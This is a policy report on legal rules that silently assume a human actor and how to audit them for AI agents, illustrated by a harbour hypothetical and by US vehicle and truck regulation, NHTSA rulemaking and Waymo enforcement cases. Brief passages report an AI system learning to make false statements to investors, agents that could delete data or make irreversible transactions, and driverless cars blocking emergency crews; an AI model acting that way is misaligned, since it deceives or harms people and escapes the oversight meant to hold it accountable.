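# Laws that assume a human decision-maker, and how to audit them before AI agents act

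## When a law assumes a human without saying so

Legal rules govern acts such as driving a vehicle, signing a form or deciding an application. For most of legal history only people could do these things, so lawmakers seldom troubled to write that a human must do them. Software can now do some of them, and what becomes of a rule then depends on how heavily it leaned on the human. An invented example shows this with less clutter than a real statute would. Suppose a harbour law contains two sentences:

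> An officer shall inspect every passenger boat before it sails for hire and, if satisfied that it is safe, sign a certificate. An officer who signs without inspecting commits an offence.

The harbour authority then gives the job to an AI agent, which orders a drone survey of the hull, reads the engine logs and issues the certificate. It is unclear whether an officer has inspected anything, whether anyone was "satisfied", and who commits the offence if the drone never flew.

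Both sentences rest on a human assumption, which means that the rule relies, whether or not it says so, on a human being performing the act it governs. These assumptions are easiest to find in defined words. If the harbour law defines "officer" as a person whom the authority appoints, the agent falls outside the definition however well it inspects. Lawyers have examined "driver" more than any other word of this kind, and driverless vehicles are the main precedent for the problem.

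A law can also assume a human by relying on human capacities. The word "satisfied" presupposes judgment, and perhaps conscience. The offence presupposes someone who knows that they skipped the inspection and whom fear of conviction might have deterred. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on criminal responsibility for AI systems, argues that software can carry out the outward act of an offence, such as breaking into a protected computer, but cannot have the guilty mind that most offences require. Software also lacks the fear of conviction. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that sanctions change human conduct through the body, assets and feelings of the person who acted, and that an AI agent has none of these in the ordinary sense.

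Natural limits are harder to spot because the text doesn't mention them. An officer who has to crawl through bilges might inspect six boats a day, and the authority sets its fees, its appeal deadlines and the size of its appeals office around that pace. An agent that inspects four hundred a day disrupts all of these arrangements without breaking the rule. Privacy scholars have argued for years that many harms of surveillance arise in this way, when watching people becomes cheap and an old practical protection disappears.

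### Persons, companies and software

A natural person is a human being. A legal person is any entity that the law lets hold rights and duties. Companies are the usual example, since a company can own a boat, owe a fine and defend a lawsuit. Interpretation statutes in Britain, Australia and Singapore extend the word "person" to companies, so searching those countries' laws for "person" will turn up many rules that do not require a human.

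Software is neither a natural person nor a legal one. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, starts from the premise that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system. Cullen O'Keefe, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, says that because the law imposes duties on persons, telling an AI to follow the law is at present like telling cows or rocks to follow it.

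Like an AI agent, a company has no body or conscience, yet companies fit into the law tolerably well. Blycha and colleagues explain that a company acts only through humans whose conduct the law attributes to it, and that its directors can face personal liability or disqualification, so there is somebody a penalty can reach behind every act. Attribution rules make this connection by treating an act done by a machine or an employee as the act of a particular person. But when an AI agent acts, no human need be involved at that moment, so a rule based on what an employee did or knew may have no conduct or knowledge to attribute.

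Wyoming law comes close to an exception. Since 2021 it has let a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that runs itself partly through computer code, register as a limited liability company, but the legal status belongs to the organisation and not to its software. The law professor Shawn Bayern goes further, arguing that existing company statutes already allow an operating agreement to give legal force to whatever an algorithm decides. If Bayern is right, software could run a company, which is a legal person, without being a legal person itself.

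In this report, an AI agent is software that pursues a goal through many steps and takes actions with legal effect, with little or no human input at each step. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) instead defines agents by skill, as systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Skill matters for whether anyone should use an agent, but it matters less for whether a rule still works, because a careless agent can issue a certificate as easily as a careful one.

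The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective investors in September 2026. The company's agents have deep access to customers' systems and run largely on their own, in some cases for days, and they could delete data or carry out financial transactions that are hard to reverse. Large retailers have embraced shopping by agents, as CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes, and every purchase is a contract. Agents' performance is still uneven. Udinmwen's (2026) *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models.

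Anthropic also concedes in its prospectus that the law of agency, product liability and professional negligence developed "in the context of human decision-making", and that it is unclear when an AI agent's act binds the user. Anthropic would gain from telling customers the matter was settled, which lends the admission some credibility, although any company has good reason to list risks generously in a prospectus.

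### What the human is there to secure

Whether it matters that the officer has gone depends on what purpose the officer served. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might want a human to play in an automated decision, including preserving jobs and acting as a backstop when the machine breaks down. In rules like the harbour law, the human mainly serves four purposes: judging the case, answering for the decision, limiting the volume of decisions, and showing respect for the person affected.

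Judgment is the obvious one. The officer may notice that a boat with perfect paperwork smells of petrol. In a real case of what can happen without it, Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, and began taking wages and tax refunds from those who did not reply, all with no human involved. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the reviewers added, but the 44% error rate suggests that simply adding a human reviewer is not enough.

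Answerability is separate from accuracy. With a name on the certificate, a drowned passenger's family has someone to question and a prosecutor has someone to charge. Crootof and colleagues accept this as legitimate where the human had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Where the human had none of these, they call that person a "liability sponge", M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang's phrase, because the person's function is to absorb blame.

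Requiring a human decision can limit volume because people are slow. For instance, regulators could reduce the dangers of high-frequency trading by requiring a human to approve each trade, which would slow trading even if the human never refused one. In the harbour, the authority cannot ground the whole fleet overnight because the officers cannot work that fast.

Respect for the person affected is the most disputed of the four. A skipper who is about to lose a season's income may have a claim to face a human being who can understand what that means. On the strong version of this view, a weighty decision by machine is degrading in itself because it reduces a person to their data. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called that position "neo-Luddite". On the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find easier to accept, the human matters because they make possible a hearing, some attention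 to individual circumstances and a chance to contest the result. If the weaker version is right, a good enough appeal procedure might replace the human at the first decision, but the strong version allows no substitute.

The same words may serve any of these purposes. The harbour law might use "an officer shall sign" for the safety certificate, the receipt for mooring fees, and the order to seize a boat. The signature on the certificate mainly ensures that someone exercises judgment and answers for it. The signature on the receipt records that money changed hands, and an agent could issue receipts with no loss to anyone. For the seizure order, requiring an officer probably serves more to respect the owner and limit the authority's power than to secure technical skill. Drafters rarely note which purpose they had in mind, and requiring a human often serves several at once. Sometimes they had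 no purpose in mind and wrote "officer" because there was nobody else to name.

### Barrier, loophole and nominal oversight

Suppose a court reads "officer" strictly and holds that the agent's certificates are void. The boats stay tied up, even though the drone finds cracks that the officers used to miss. If the law required a signature only to secure a sound inspection, the rule is a barrier, meaning that it blocks an agent although the rule's purpose could be met without a human. But if the legislature wanted a person whom a prosecutor could charge, the court has applied the rule properly, and the boats stay idle as a result.

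Suppose instead that everyone accepts the certificates. One night the agent certifies four hundred boats without sending out the drone. The offence applies to "an officer who signs without inspecting", and no officer signed. This is a loophole, where a duty or penalty binds nobody because it attaches to a human actor who is no longer there. The Law Commission gives a commercial example in which a company lets an AI system write to investors, the system learns that false statements sell, and no employee reads the letters. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, it is a crime to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly. The system cannot commit that crime, and a prosecutor may struggle to show that the company knew of any particular falsehood or unreasonably risked one.

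A cautious harbour authority might try to avoid both results by keeping one officer to sign the certificates the agent prepares overnight. With four hundred certificates to sign in an eight-hour day, the officer has seventy-two seconds for each boat. The certificates are valid and each has a name on it, but this is nominal oversight, in which a human still signs or reviews but has no real chance of changing the outcome. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only when the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. The harbour officer may have the authority but lacks the information and the time.

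Three questions distinguish the failures in the boat example: whether the boat may sail, whom a prosecutor could charge under the rule, and whether the officer could have refused. A barrier keeps the boat in harbour, while a loophole lets it sail with nobody to charge. Under nominal oversight, the boat sails and someone can be charged, but the officer could not have refused. This failure is the hardest to detect because only the third question reveals it. Fixing one failure can also cause another. A court that reads "officer" more broadly to remove a barrier may open a loophole, and an authority that requires a signature to close the loophole may get nominal oversight instead.

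Some lawyers think the worry about loopholes is overdone. In September 2026 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, rejected the notion of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. A 2024 post on the Oxford Law Blogs argues similarly that the people who design, deploy and use AI are the real parties, and that the law should hold them to standards that do not depend on what the software intended. That approach is sensible for new rules but helps less with an existing rule whose text names only the officer. The Law Commission seems right that gaps in liability are possible rather than certain, and that some may be tolerable, since nobody is liable for plenty of the harm that humans cause either.

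### Rules that name the human, and rules that never needed one

The harbour law doesn't mention machines, but some statutes expressly require a human. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) collects American examples. Rhode Island requires grocery stores to run at least one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts, and seven states have recently passed laws that require human involvement in decisions on insurance coverage or reimbursement. These are express human-only rules, written by legislators who considered machines and chose to require a person. Such a rule can still create a barrier or lead to nominal oversight, but its drafters clearly meant a human. Rinehart discusses these rules alongside occupational licences, which cover around a fifth of American jobs. Many licensing laws were written before anything could compete with a human practitioner, so not all of them can be read as a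 deliberate choice to require one.

Technology-neutral rules, by contrast, still work when an AI agent replaces a person. "The owner of a passenger boat is liable if it sails with a leaking hull" applies whether an officer, an agent or nobody looked at the hull, because the duty rests on the owner, who can still be held liable afterwards. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v Air Canada* in 2024. After its chatbot misinformed a customer, the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this submission remarkable and held the airline responsible.

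A law can assume a human decision-maker without mentioning one. "The owner shall take reasonable care" does not mention a human, but the standard is what a reasonable person would do, and it is unsettled how that standard applies to a decision no person made. An audit therefore cannot rely on a rule's wording and has to test each provision by asking how it would apply to an AI agent. A few recent statutes make the comparison with a human explicit. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) notes that California's and New York's laws on the most capable ("frontier") AI models both refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if committed by a human". That phrase let the drafters describe the harm without having to attribute a guilty mind to the model.

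## How road and truck rules were reviewed for references to a human driver

Two sets of US federal rules define "driver" differently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover how manufacturers build vehicles, from the brakes to the windscreen wipers. For an ordinary car, federal regulation ends with these standards, and the states license the driver and set the traffic laws. Trucks and buses in interstate commerce must also meet the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations, which cover the driver's training, health, sobriety and working hours. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, reviewed the vehicle standards in 2016 and the truck rules in 2018 to find where each depended on a human driver.

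Both reviews considered future vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 4, the ADS doesn't need a human to take over within set conditions, such as certain roads or weather, and at Level 5 it operates without those limits.

### Searching the vehicle standards

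Volpe's reviewers went through the vehicle standards twice. On the first pass, they looked for explicit and implicit references to a driver. Explicit references use the word "driver", which the standards define as "the occupant of a motor vehicle seated immediately behind the steering control system". Implicit references are requirements that assume a human occupant, such as a display that is visible from a particular seat or a control that a foot can press.

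The definition identifies the driver by where a person sits, not by what that person does. Someone asleep at the wheel of a self-steering car still counts as the driver. If a car has no steering wheel, it has no driver under this definition, however well its automated driving system (ADS) drives.

On the second pass the reviewers tested the standards against 13 imagined vehicles, which ranged from cars with limited automation to driverless ones with unusual cabins and no manual controls. For automated vehicles that kept a conventional design, they found possible problems in only two standards, one on theft and rollaway prevention and one on light-vehicle brakes. They found possible problems in many more standards for designs without manual controls, including those on controls and displays, rear visibility and crash protection for occupants.

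The second pass was worth doing because it addressed a different question from the first. A standard can mention the driver in every paragraph and still pose no difficulty for an automated car that has a seat, a wheel and pedals in the usual places. The reviewers flagged standards generously and called their results preliminary, so their list is better read as a guide to possible problems than as a count of barriers. NHTSA (2018) attached the list when it asked the public which rules stood in the way of automated vehicles.

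The result for conventional designs means only that a manufacturer could certify the car. The standards assumed that a licensed human would do the driving, so they contained no test of how well the ADS drives.

### Truck rules that never required a driver

The truck rules were harder to review because they regulate the driver directly. For *Review of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations for Automated Commercial Vehicles* (Perlman, Bogard and colleagues, 2018), four reviewers each read the full text of the rules once, then divided it up for a closer reading, with two people on every part. They looked for passages that an automated truck could not obey, that an inspector could not enforce, or that would be a burden to obey without improving safety. A limit on driving hours is an example of the last, because software does not tire. As in 2016, the reviewers flagged anything doubtful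 and left the regulator to decide whether a conflict was real.

The reviewers tested the text against thirteen operating concepts. In some, a human drives part of the time. In others, a technician rides along to look after the cargo and equipment. In the most advanced, a supervisor monitors remotely, perhaps overseeing several trucks at once. The reviewers also searched separately for "loopholes", their term for requirements that the rules assume but don't state.

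The review's most important finding came from this second search, in which the reviewers found no explicit requirement that a truck have a human driver. They found duties on drivers instead, typically in the form "No person shall operate a commercial motor vehicle unless" that person has passed certain tests. Such a rule requires a licence only if a person drives the truck, so a truck that no person drives cannot break it. The limits on alcohol, drugs and working hours have the same structure. Read literally, they bind nobody when there is no human driver, and the regulations do not replace them with a test of the ADS's driving.

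A court might not read the rules so literally. Some duties make little sense without a person on board, such as the requirement that a driver inspect the cargo within the first 50 miles and again every three hours or 150 miles. A judge could take such provisions as evidence that the whole scheme presupposes a human. Perlman and colleagues also point to a broad ban on operating a vehicle in a condition likely to cause an accident, which officials might apply to an ADS that its developer had not tested rigorously. The loophole is therefore a serious possibility but not a certainty. The same regulations can also exempt a driverless truck from the licensing test yet keep it from traveling more than 50 miles, because no one is on board to inspect the cargo.

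A search for the word "driver" would have missed some of the assumptions, because they left almost no trace in the wording. Brakes and tyres wear while staying within legal limits, and an experienced driver notices the change and adjusts. An ADS may need some equivalent feedback, which rules written for human drivers had no reason to include. The definition of a reportable accident includes damage that requires a vehicle to be towed away. A bump that a human driver could have driven away from might crack a sensor and strand a driverless truck, and the tow could then count against the carrier's safety rating. The weight thresholds may also assume a paid driver. Without drivers' wages to pay, a carrier might replace one heavy truck with several light vans that fall outside the truck rules.

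### Five candidates for the driver

Most of the other problems depended on a single definition. The truck rules define a driver as "any person who operates any commercial motor vehicle", and a person as an individual, a partnership, a corporation or another organised group. Unlike the definition in the vehicle standards, this one is based on operating the vehicle and does not mention a seat. Perlman and colleagues listed five candidates who might fit the definition.

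The technician on board oversees the truck but never expects to drive it. Technicians could comply with the rules for drivers, but they would have to learn skills the job never uses, such as reversing a truck in a straight line and choosing gears for a hill. It is also unclear whether a technician watching the automated driving system is "at the driving controls", or is allowed to sleep in the berth while the truck is moving.

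The automated driving system (ADS) is the most natural answer to who is driving, but it fits the text worst. The list of persons does not include software. If a regulator added it, the ADS would be subject to a medical rule about missing limbs, a ban on drinking and a limit on its hours, and it could comply with all of them without making the road any safer.

The manufacturer or developer easily fits the definition of a person, which includes corporations. It can hold a duty and pay a fine but, like the software, cannot take an eye test. Another candidate is the human driver and the ADS together, which suits trucks where control passes back and forth between them. The licensing and sobriety rules can then apply to the human, although it remains uncertain which of the two is operating the truck at a given moment.

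The remote supervisor comes closest to fitting the existing duties. Limits on alcohol and hours make sense for someone watching trucks on a screen, and air traffic controllers already work under similar limits. But the supervisor may never need to drive a truck or tie down a load, and cannot inspect cargo from an office.

The table condenses Perlman and colleagues' summary of issues. "Depends" means the answer depends on who counts as the driver or operator, or on how broadly a particular rule applies.

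| Issue in the truck rules | Human drives at least sometimes | Technician on board | Remote supervisor only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat belt at the driver's seat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General bans on unsafe operation and equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skills, knowledge and licensing | No | Depends | Depends |
| Meaning of "safety-sensitive function" | In one concept | Depends | Depends |
| Hours of service | In one concept | Depends | Depends |
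| Alcohol and drug limits | In one concept | No | Depends |
| Physical fitness | No | Depends | Depends |
| Inspecting equipment and securing cargo | No | No | Yes |
| Definition of "disabling damage" | No | No | Yes |

A regulator could settle many of the "depends" entries by deciding who the driver is. The last two rows would remain unresolved, because no choice of driver would put a person beside the truck. None of the five candidates fits every duty either, because the old rules give the "driver" a set of tasks that automation divides among several people and a machine.

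### NHTSA's letter to Google

NHTSA had already tried to solve the problem by interpretation. In November 2015, Google asked how it could certify a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Google had left them out because it feared that passengers who overrode the ADS would make the car less safe. It suggested that NHTSA might treat references to a driver as meaningless for such a car, treat the ADS as the driver, or, for some provisions, treat whoever sat in the left front seat as the driver.

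NHTSA (2016) treated the automated driving system (ADS) as the driver of Google's car. No occupant could steer the car, so the agency identified the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was driving it. This interpretation covered only the vehicle standards and the design Google had described, so it did not make software a lawful driver in general. The agency also reserved the right to change its interpretation.

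It also left Google unable to certify the car. The brake standard required the driver to work the service brakes "by means of a foot control", which an ADS cannot do. Another standard required a headlamp switch that the driver could work by hand or foot, and a third measured stability control by the angle of a steering wheel. Google argued that its car would stop just as safely. NHTSA did not dispute this, but replied that an interpretation can clarify a rule but cannot contradict its plain words. To change those words, the agency would need rulemaking, with a published proposal and public comment.

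Other provisions could be read to cover an ADS, but NHTSA had no way to test compliance with them. Warning lights, for example, must be visible to the driver, and NHTSA accepted that the ADS could be the one to "see" them. But American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency checks them afterwards using set procedures. It had no procedure for checking what is visible to software, and it would not interpret the car as compliant until it had one. It took the same view of the rear-visibility standard.

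A few provisions were easy to resolve. A tyre-information label belongs on the "driver's side" door pillar, and NHTSA agreed that Google could put it on the left. NHTSA also questioned whether a car that no human can drive needs windscreen wipers. For the unresolved provisions, it pointed Google to exemptions, which a manufacturer can seek by showing that its design is as safe as the standard requires.

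NHTSA's caution was sensible. Accepting the suggestion that "driver" was meaningless would have removed a barrier, but it would also have let Google argue that the duties tied to the word no longer applied. Naming a new driver preserved those duties but did not resolve the rules' references to hands, feet and eyes.

### Deeming a driver, or dividing up the job

Legislatures have more freedom than an agency interpreting its own rules. Several American states have used a deeming provision, a clause that requires courts to treat one thing as another. Under a 2019 Florida law, the ADS counts as the operator while it is driving, whether or not anyone is in the vehicle. In 2017, Texas made the owner of the ADS the operator for judging compliance with traffic law, and treated the ADS as licensed. Georgia's 2017 definition of an operator includes a person who causes a fully autonomous vehicle to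 move.

All of these clauses allow the vehicle on the road, but they differ in who takes on the driver's duties. In Texas, the operator is a person or company that can pay a fine. Florida's clause makes a machine the operator, and because a machine can't pay a fine, the clause needs an accompanying rule to establish who is responsible when, for example, a police officer issues a ticket.

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries but not the United States, expressly requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Volpe's reviewers looked for such a requirement in the truck rules and did not find one. Article 34*bis* of the Convention, in force since July 2022, deems the requirement satisfied while a vehicle is using an ADS that complies with a country's technical rules and its laws on operation, but only within that country. The article does not make the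 ADS a driver, and it leaves each country to decide who takes on the driver's duties.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in answering that question. It divides the driver's responsibilities among several parties. An "authorised self-driving entity", likely to be the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives, under a standard that Parliament based on careful human driving. A "user-in-charge" sits in the vehicle and must be able to take over. While the ADS is driving, this person cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and roadworthiness. If a journey needs no user-in-charge, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" oversees it. Companies that withhold safety information from the regulator, or provide false safety information, can commit a criminal offence.

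The weak point is the user-in-charge, who loses immunity by failing to take over in time when the ADS signals for a takeover. How fair this is depends on how much warning the person gets. Volpe's truck concepts ranged from two to five seconds' warning in a partly automated truck to at least sixty in a highly automated one, and a human given two seconds has close to nominal oversight. The Act requires a vehicle to give sufficient warning before it can be authorised, which helps if the regulator sets a realistic period.

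Dividing the driver's job into separate roles fits what the truck review found, because each role can have its own duties. A remote supervisor, for example, should be sober and rested but has little need for a reversing test. A deeming provision can be a single sentence, but the British scheme needs authorisations, licences and detailed regulations, which take longer to put in place. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, and in 2025 the government was aiming to have it fully in force in the second half of 2027.

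### Where the federal rules stand in late 2026

In the United States, NHTSA has begun the rulemaking that it told Google would be necessary. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes the status of that work at the end of July. In March the agency proposed to drop the requirements for a gear display, defroster and wipers in ADS vehicles without manual controls. In April it proposed that the tyre label go on the left where a vehicle has no driver's side, the same answer it had given Google by letter ten years earlier. In June it proposed to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive. The required stopping distances would stay the same, but testers would measure them differently.

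The next proposal covered lighting, and its comment period ran until 25 November, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels*. Besides removing manual controls, it would let driverless trucks show blue-green lights so that other motorists can tell that no human is overseeing the truck, as Garner-Bunch reported in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (2026). Most of the proposals remove provisions that a human driver used to need, but this one also adds something that other road users may need when there is no driver.

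The existing brake standard applies until a final rule takes effect, according to *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Companies that want to sell or deploy a car without pedals before then still need an exemption. NHTSA used to fix an exemption's conditions for the life of the vehicle, but now lets them change as the automated driving system improves.

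Sources disagree about how much the amendments will achieve. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* suggests that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the updates are complete. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, which dealt with the earlier proposals, expected many barriers to remain. Sidley's view seems better supported for now, because the proposals cover six standards, while the final volume of NHTSA's research on adapting the standards, published in December 2025, covered 23. The agency says it has more rulemakings in progress.

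Progress on the loophole has been slower. The brake amendment would ensure that a vehicle can stop when the ADS commands it to, but not that the ADS gives the command at the right moment. That takes driving skill, which the states test in humans through the licence. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for ADS, but Sidley noted that it had yet to propose any by late June. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the agency also withdrew a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. In June, the United States voted for a global technical regulation under which manufacturers must submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the ADS is safe, but the vote doesn't by itself change American law. For now, the main federal check on how an ADS drives is NHTSA's power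 to investigate defects and oversee recalls, which it uses after vehicles are on the road.

The truck rules are further behind. In October 2018, seven months after Volpe's review, the Department of Transportation announced in *Automated Vehicles 3.0* that it would adapt the definitions of "driver" and "operator" so that they could include an automated system. Its September 2026 strategy outlined future regulations for driverless trucks (Lockridge, *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, 2026), but in October, eight years after the announcement, the department was still working on the update (Garner-Bunch, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*, 2026). Regulators have meanwhile dealt with some obstacles one at a time, for example by granting a five-year exemption from putting out warning triangles (Garner-Bunch, *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*,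 2026).

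## What happened when vehicles drove without drivers

Driverless vehicles went into commercial service under the old federal definitions while regulators were still revising them. Waymo, which grew out of the Google project that wrote to NHTSA, now sells rides in more than a dozen American cities. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, began its self-driving freight service in Texas in May 2025. Police officers, parking inspectors and truck regulators have had to apply rules written for drivers to vehicles that have none, and they have encountered a loophole, a barrier and nominal oversight.

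### Traffic offences with nobody to cite

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn. They found nobody at the wheel and let the car go because they had no driver to ticket. Until 1 July 2026, police in the state could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation, such as speeding or running a red light.

Because of the loophole, nobody received the usual penalty for ordinary bad driving, but the state could already act against a company's permits. In 2023 it suspended those of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival.

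A 2024 statute, AB 1777, created a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to deal with this. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, explains the procedure in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). An officer who sees an apparent violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer of the driving technology. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends it to an address the manufacturer has supplied.

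The manufacturer has 72 hours from receipt to submit the notice to the DMV. If the officer reasonably believed that the driving put other people at risk of injury, they can mark the notice for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. If a manufacturer misses a deadline, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit for driverless testing or deployment.

The notice carries no fine. The police give it to the company, and the company reports it to the DMV. According to the law firm Covington, the DMV can also demand information from a manufacturer about traffic violations, and manufacturers have separate duties to report their vehicles' breaches of traffic law. A company that withheld a notice would therefore be taking a risk, but the system still relies on the company's honesty more than a speeding ticket relies on the motorist's.

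California's new rules work mainly through the permit. To get one, a manufacturer must submit a safety case covering at least 14 areas, and the DMV evaluates its substance. Before driverless commercial service, a light vehicle must complete at least 100,000 miles of testing and a heavy one at least a million. California therefore checks driving ability before deployment, which the federal rules still do not require. The regulations may be changed or struck down, because the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have sued the DMV over them (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*).

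DeGeurin (2026) reports in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* that as many as five Waymos blocked police and emergency crews responding to a shooting in Austin this spring. A human driver can see the lights and pull over, or obey an officer who shouts. To replace those signals, California officials can now send manufacturers an electronic message that marks out an area to avoid, and one of the new duties requires the manufacturer to direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.

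### Parking tickets and the price of a violation

Parking inspectors never had the same difficulty. A parked car usually has nobody in it, so parking law already had to work without a driver. It attaches the ticket to the vehicle and holds the owner responsible.

Waymo has paid many of these tickets. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) cites city figures of 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 in 2026 by 19 July. Fines from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 came to $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. In all of 2024, Waymo received 589 tickets, with fines of $65,065.

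These totals show that the duty still binds someone, but not that Waymo's cars park worse than they used to. The service grew rapidly over the same period, and the company does not disclose how many cars it runs in the city. It is also unclear how a human taxi fleet of the same size would compare.

The ticket locations are better evidence about deterrence. Two addresses near Fisherman's Wharf, two blocks apart, kept drawing tickets and account for 946 of them, more than a tenth of the total. If the fines mattered much to the company, it would probably have told its cars to stop somewhere else. Perhaps there is nowhere legal to drop off passengers nearby, in which case a human driver might also accept an occasional ticket.

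The size of the fines suggests why. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area in August 2025, and the fines come to roughly two dollars a day for each of 800 cars. The true figure for San Francisco is higher if many of those cars worked elsewhere in the region, but it would have to be many times higher to matter much to a robotaxi business. Waymo pays the fines as a routine business expense, through a city programme for fleets that sends consolidated invoices and does not let participants contest individual tickets.

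Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Gazetteer SF that fines are "nothing to Waymo" and would not change its behaviour. This supports California's decision to leave fines out of the notice. But Koopman doubted that any plausible number of notices would lead the DMV to revoke Waymo's permit. If he is right, police can now report a moving violation, but the report has little consequence.

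California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV said that Waymos had kept driving into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the incidents near the Highway 101 site had caused no injuries or collisions.

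The company then stopped using freeways everywhere in the United States, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's restriction changed how the fleet drove in three other states. The comparison with parking is rough, since Waymo has far more to fear from a freeway crash than from a blocked bus stand and would have had reason to act even without the ban. But the company clearly took the permit seriously.

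The effect of the notices is less clear, because the DMV based its decision on the incidents themselves, and how many notices police issued in the first months remains uncertain. Koopman was talking about revocation, which has not happened. The ban does weaken the idea that a permit is too blunt a tool for regulators to use, because the DMV was able to ban the vehicles from freeways and still allow them on city streets.

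The two kinds of ticket suggest that lawmakers should place duties on someone who is still there when the driver is not, such as an owner, manufacturer or permit holder. The size of the penalty also assumes a human driver. A $115 fine makes most people look for another space. A motorist who ignores enough moving violations can also lose their licence, and the nearest equivalent for a company is a restriction on its permit. An auditor who checked the parking rule only for references to a driver would correctly pass it as technology-neutral, but would miss that the fine loses most of its power to deter when a company pays it.

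### Warning triangles

When a truck stops on the road or the shoulder for anything other than ordinary traffic, federal rules require its driver to switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, place warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, in front of and behind the truck. The rules adjust the triangles' positions for bends and hilltops, where approaching motorists might otherwise see the truck too late. An automated driving system can switch on the lights but cannot place the triangles.

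Waymo and Aurora asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which writes the truck rules, for an exemption so that driverless trucks could use flashing amber beacons mounted high on the cab. Their request, which FMCSA published in March 2023, covered three provisions. The first required the driver to set out warning devices. The second required a truck's outside lamps to burn steadily, and the third listed the acceptable warning devices, which did not include beacons. Only the first depended on a human. A reviewer who searched only for rules that mention drivers would have found it but missed the two equipment rules that ruled out beacons as a substitute.

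FMCSA can grant an exemption only if the result is likely to be at least as safe as following the rule. The companies relied on two studies from 2022. In the first, which Waymo sponsored, 48 people drove past stopped trucks on a test track in Virginia. In the second, Aurora recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted to a truck on the shoulder of a Texas interstate. According to the companies, motorists responded to the beacons about as well as they did to triangles. Of 51 public comments, 25 broadly supported the request, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral.

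The agency refused in December 2024. FMCSA gives its reasons in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). The most persuasive is that a beacon stays on the cab, at the front of the truck, while a person can put a triangle well behind the trailer or ahead of a bend. In daytime runs at the curve on the Virginia track, 9 of 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck with beacons, compared with all 12 for the truck with triangles. With so few drivers, the difference could easily be chance, but it is what we would expect from where the devices were placed.

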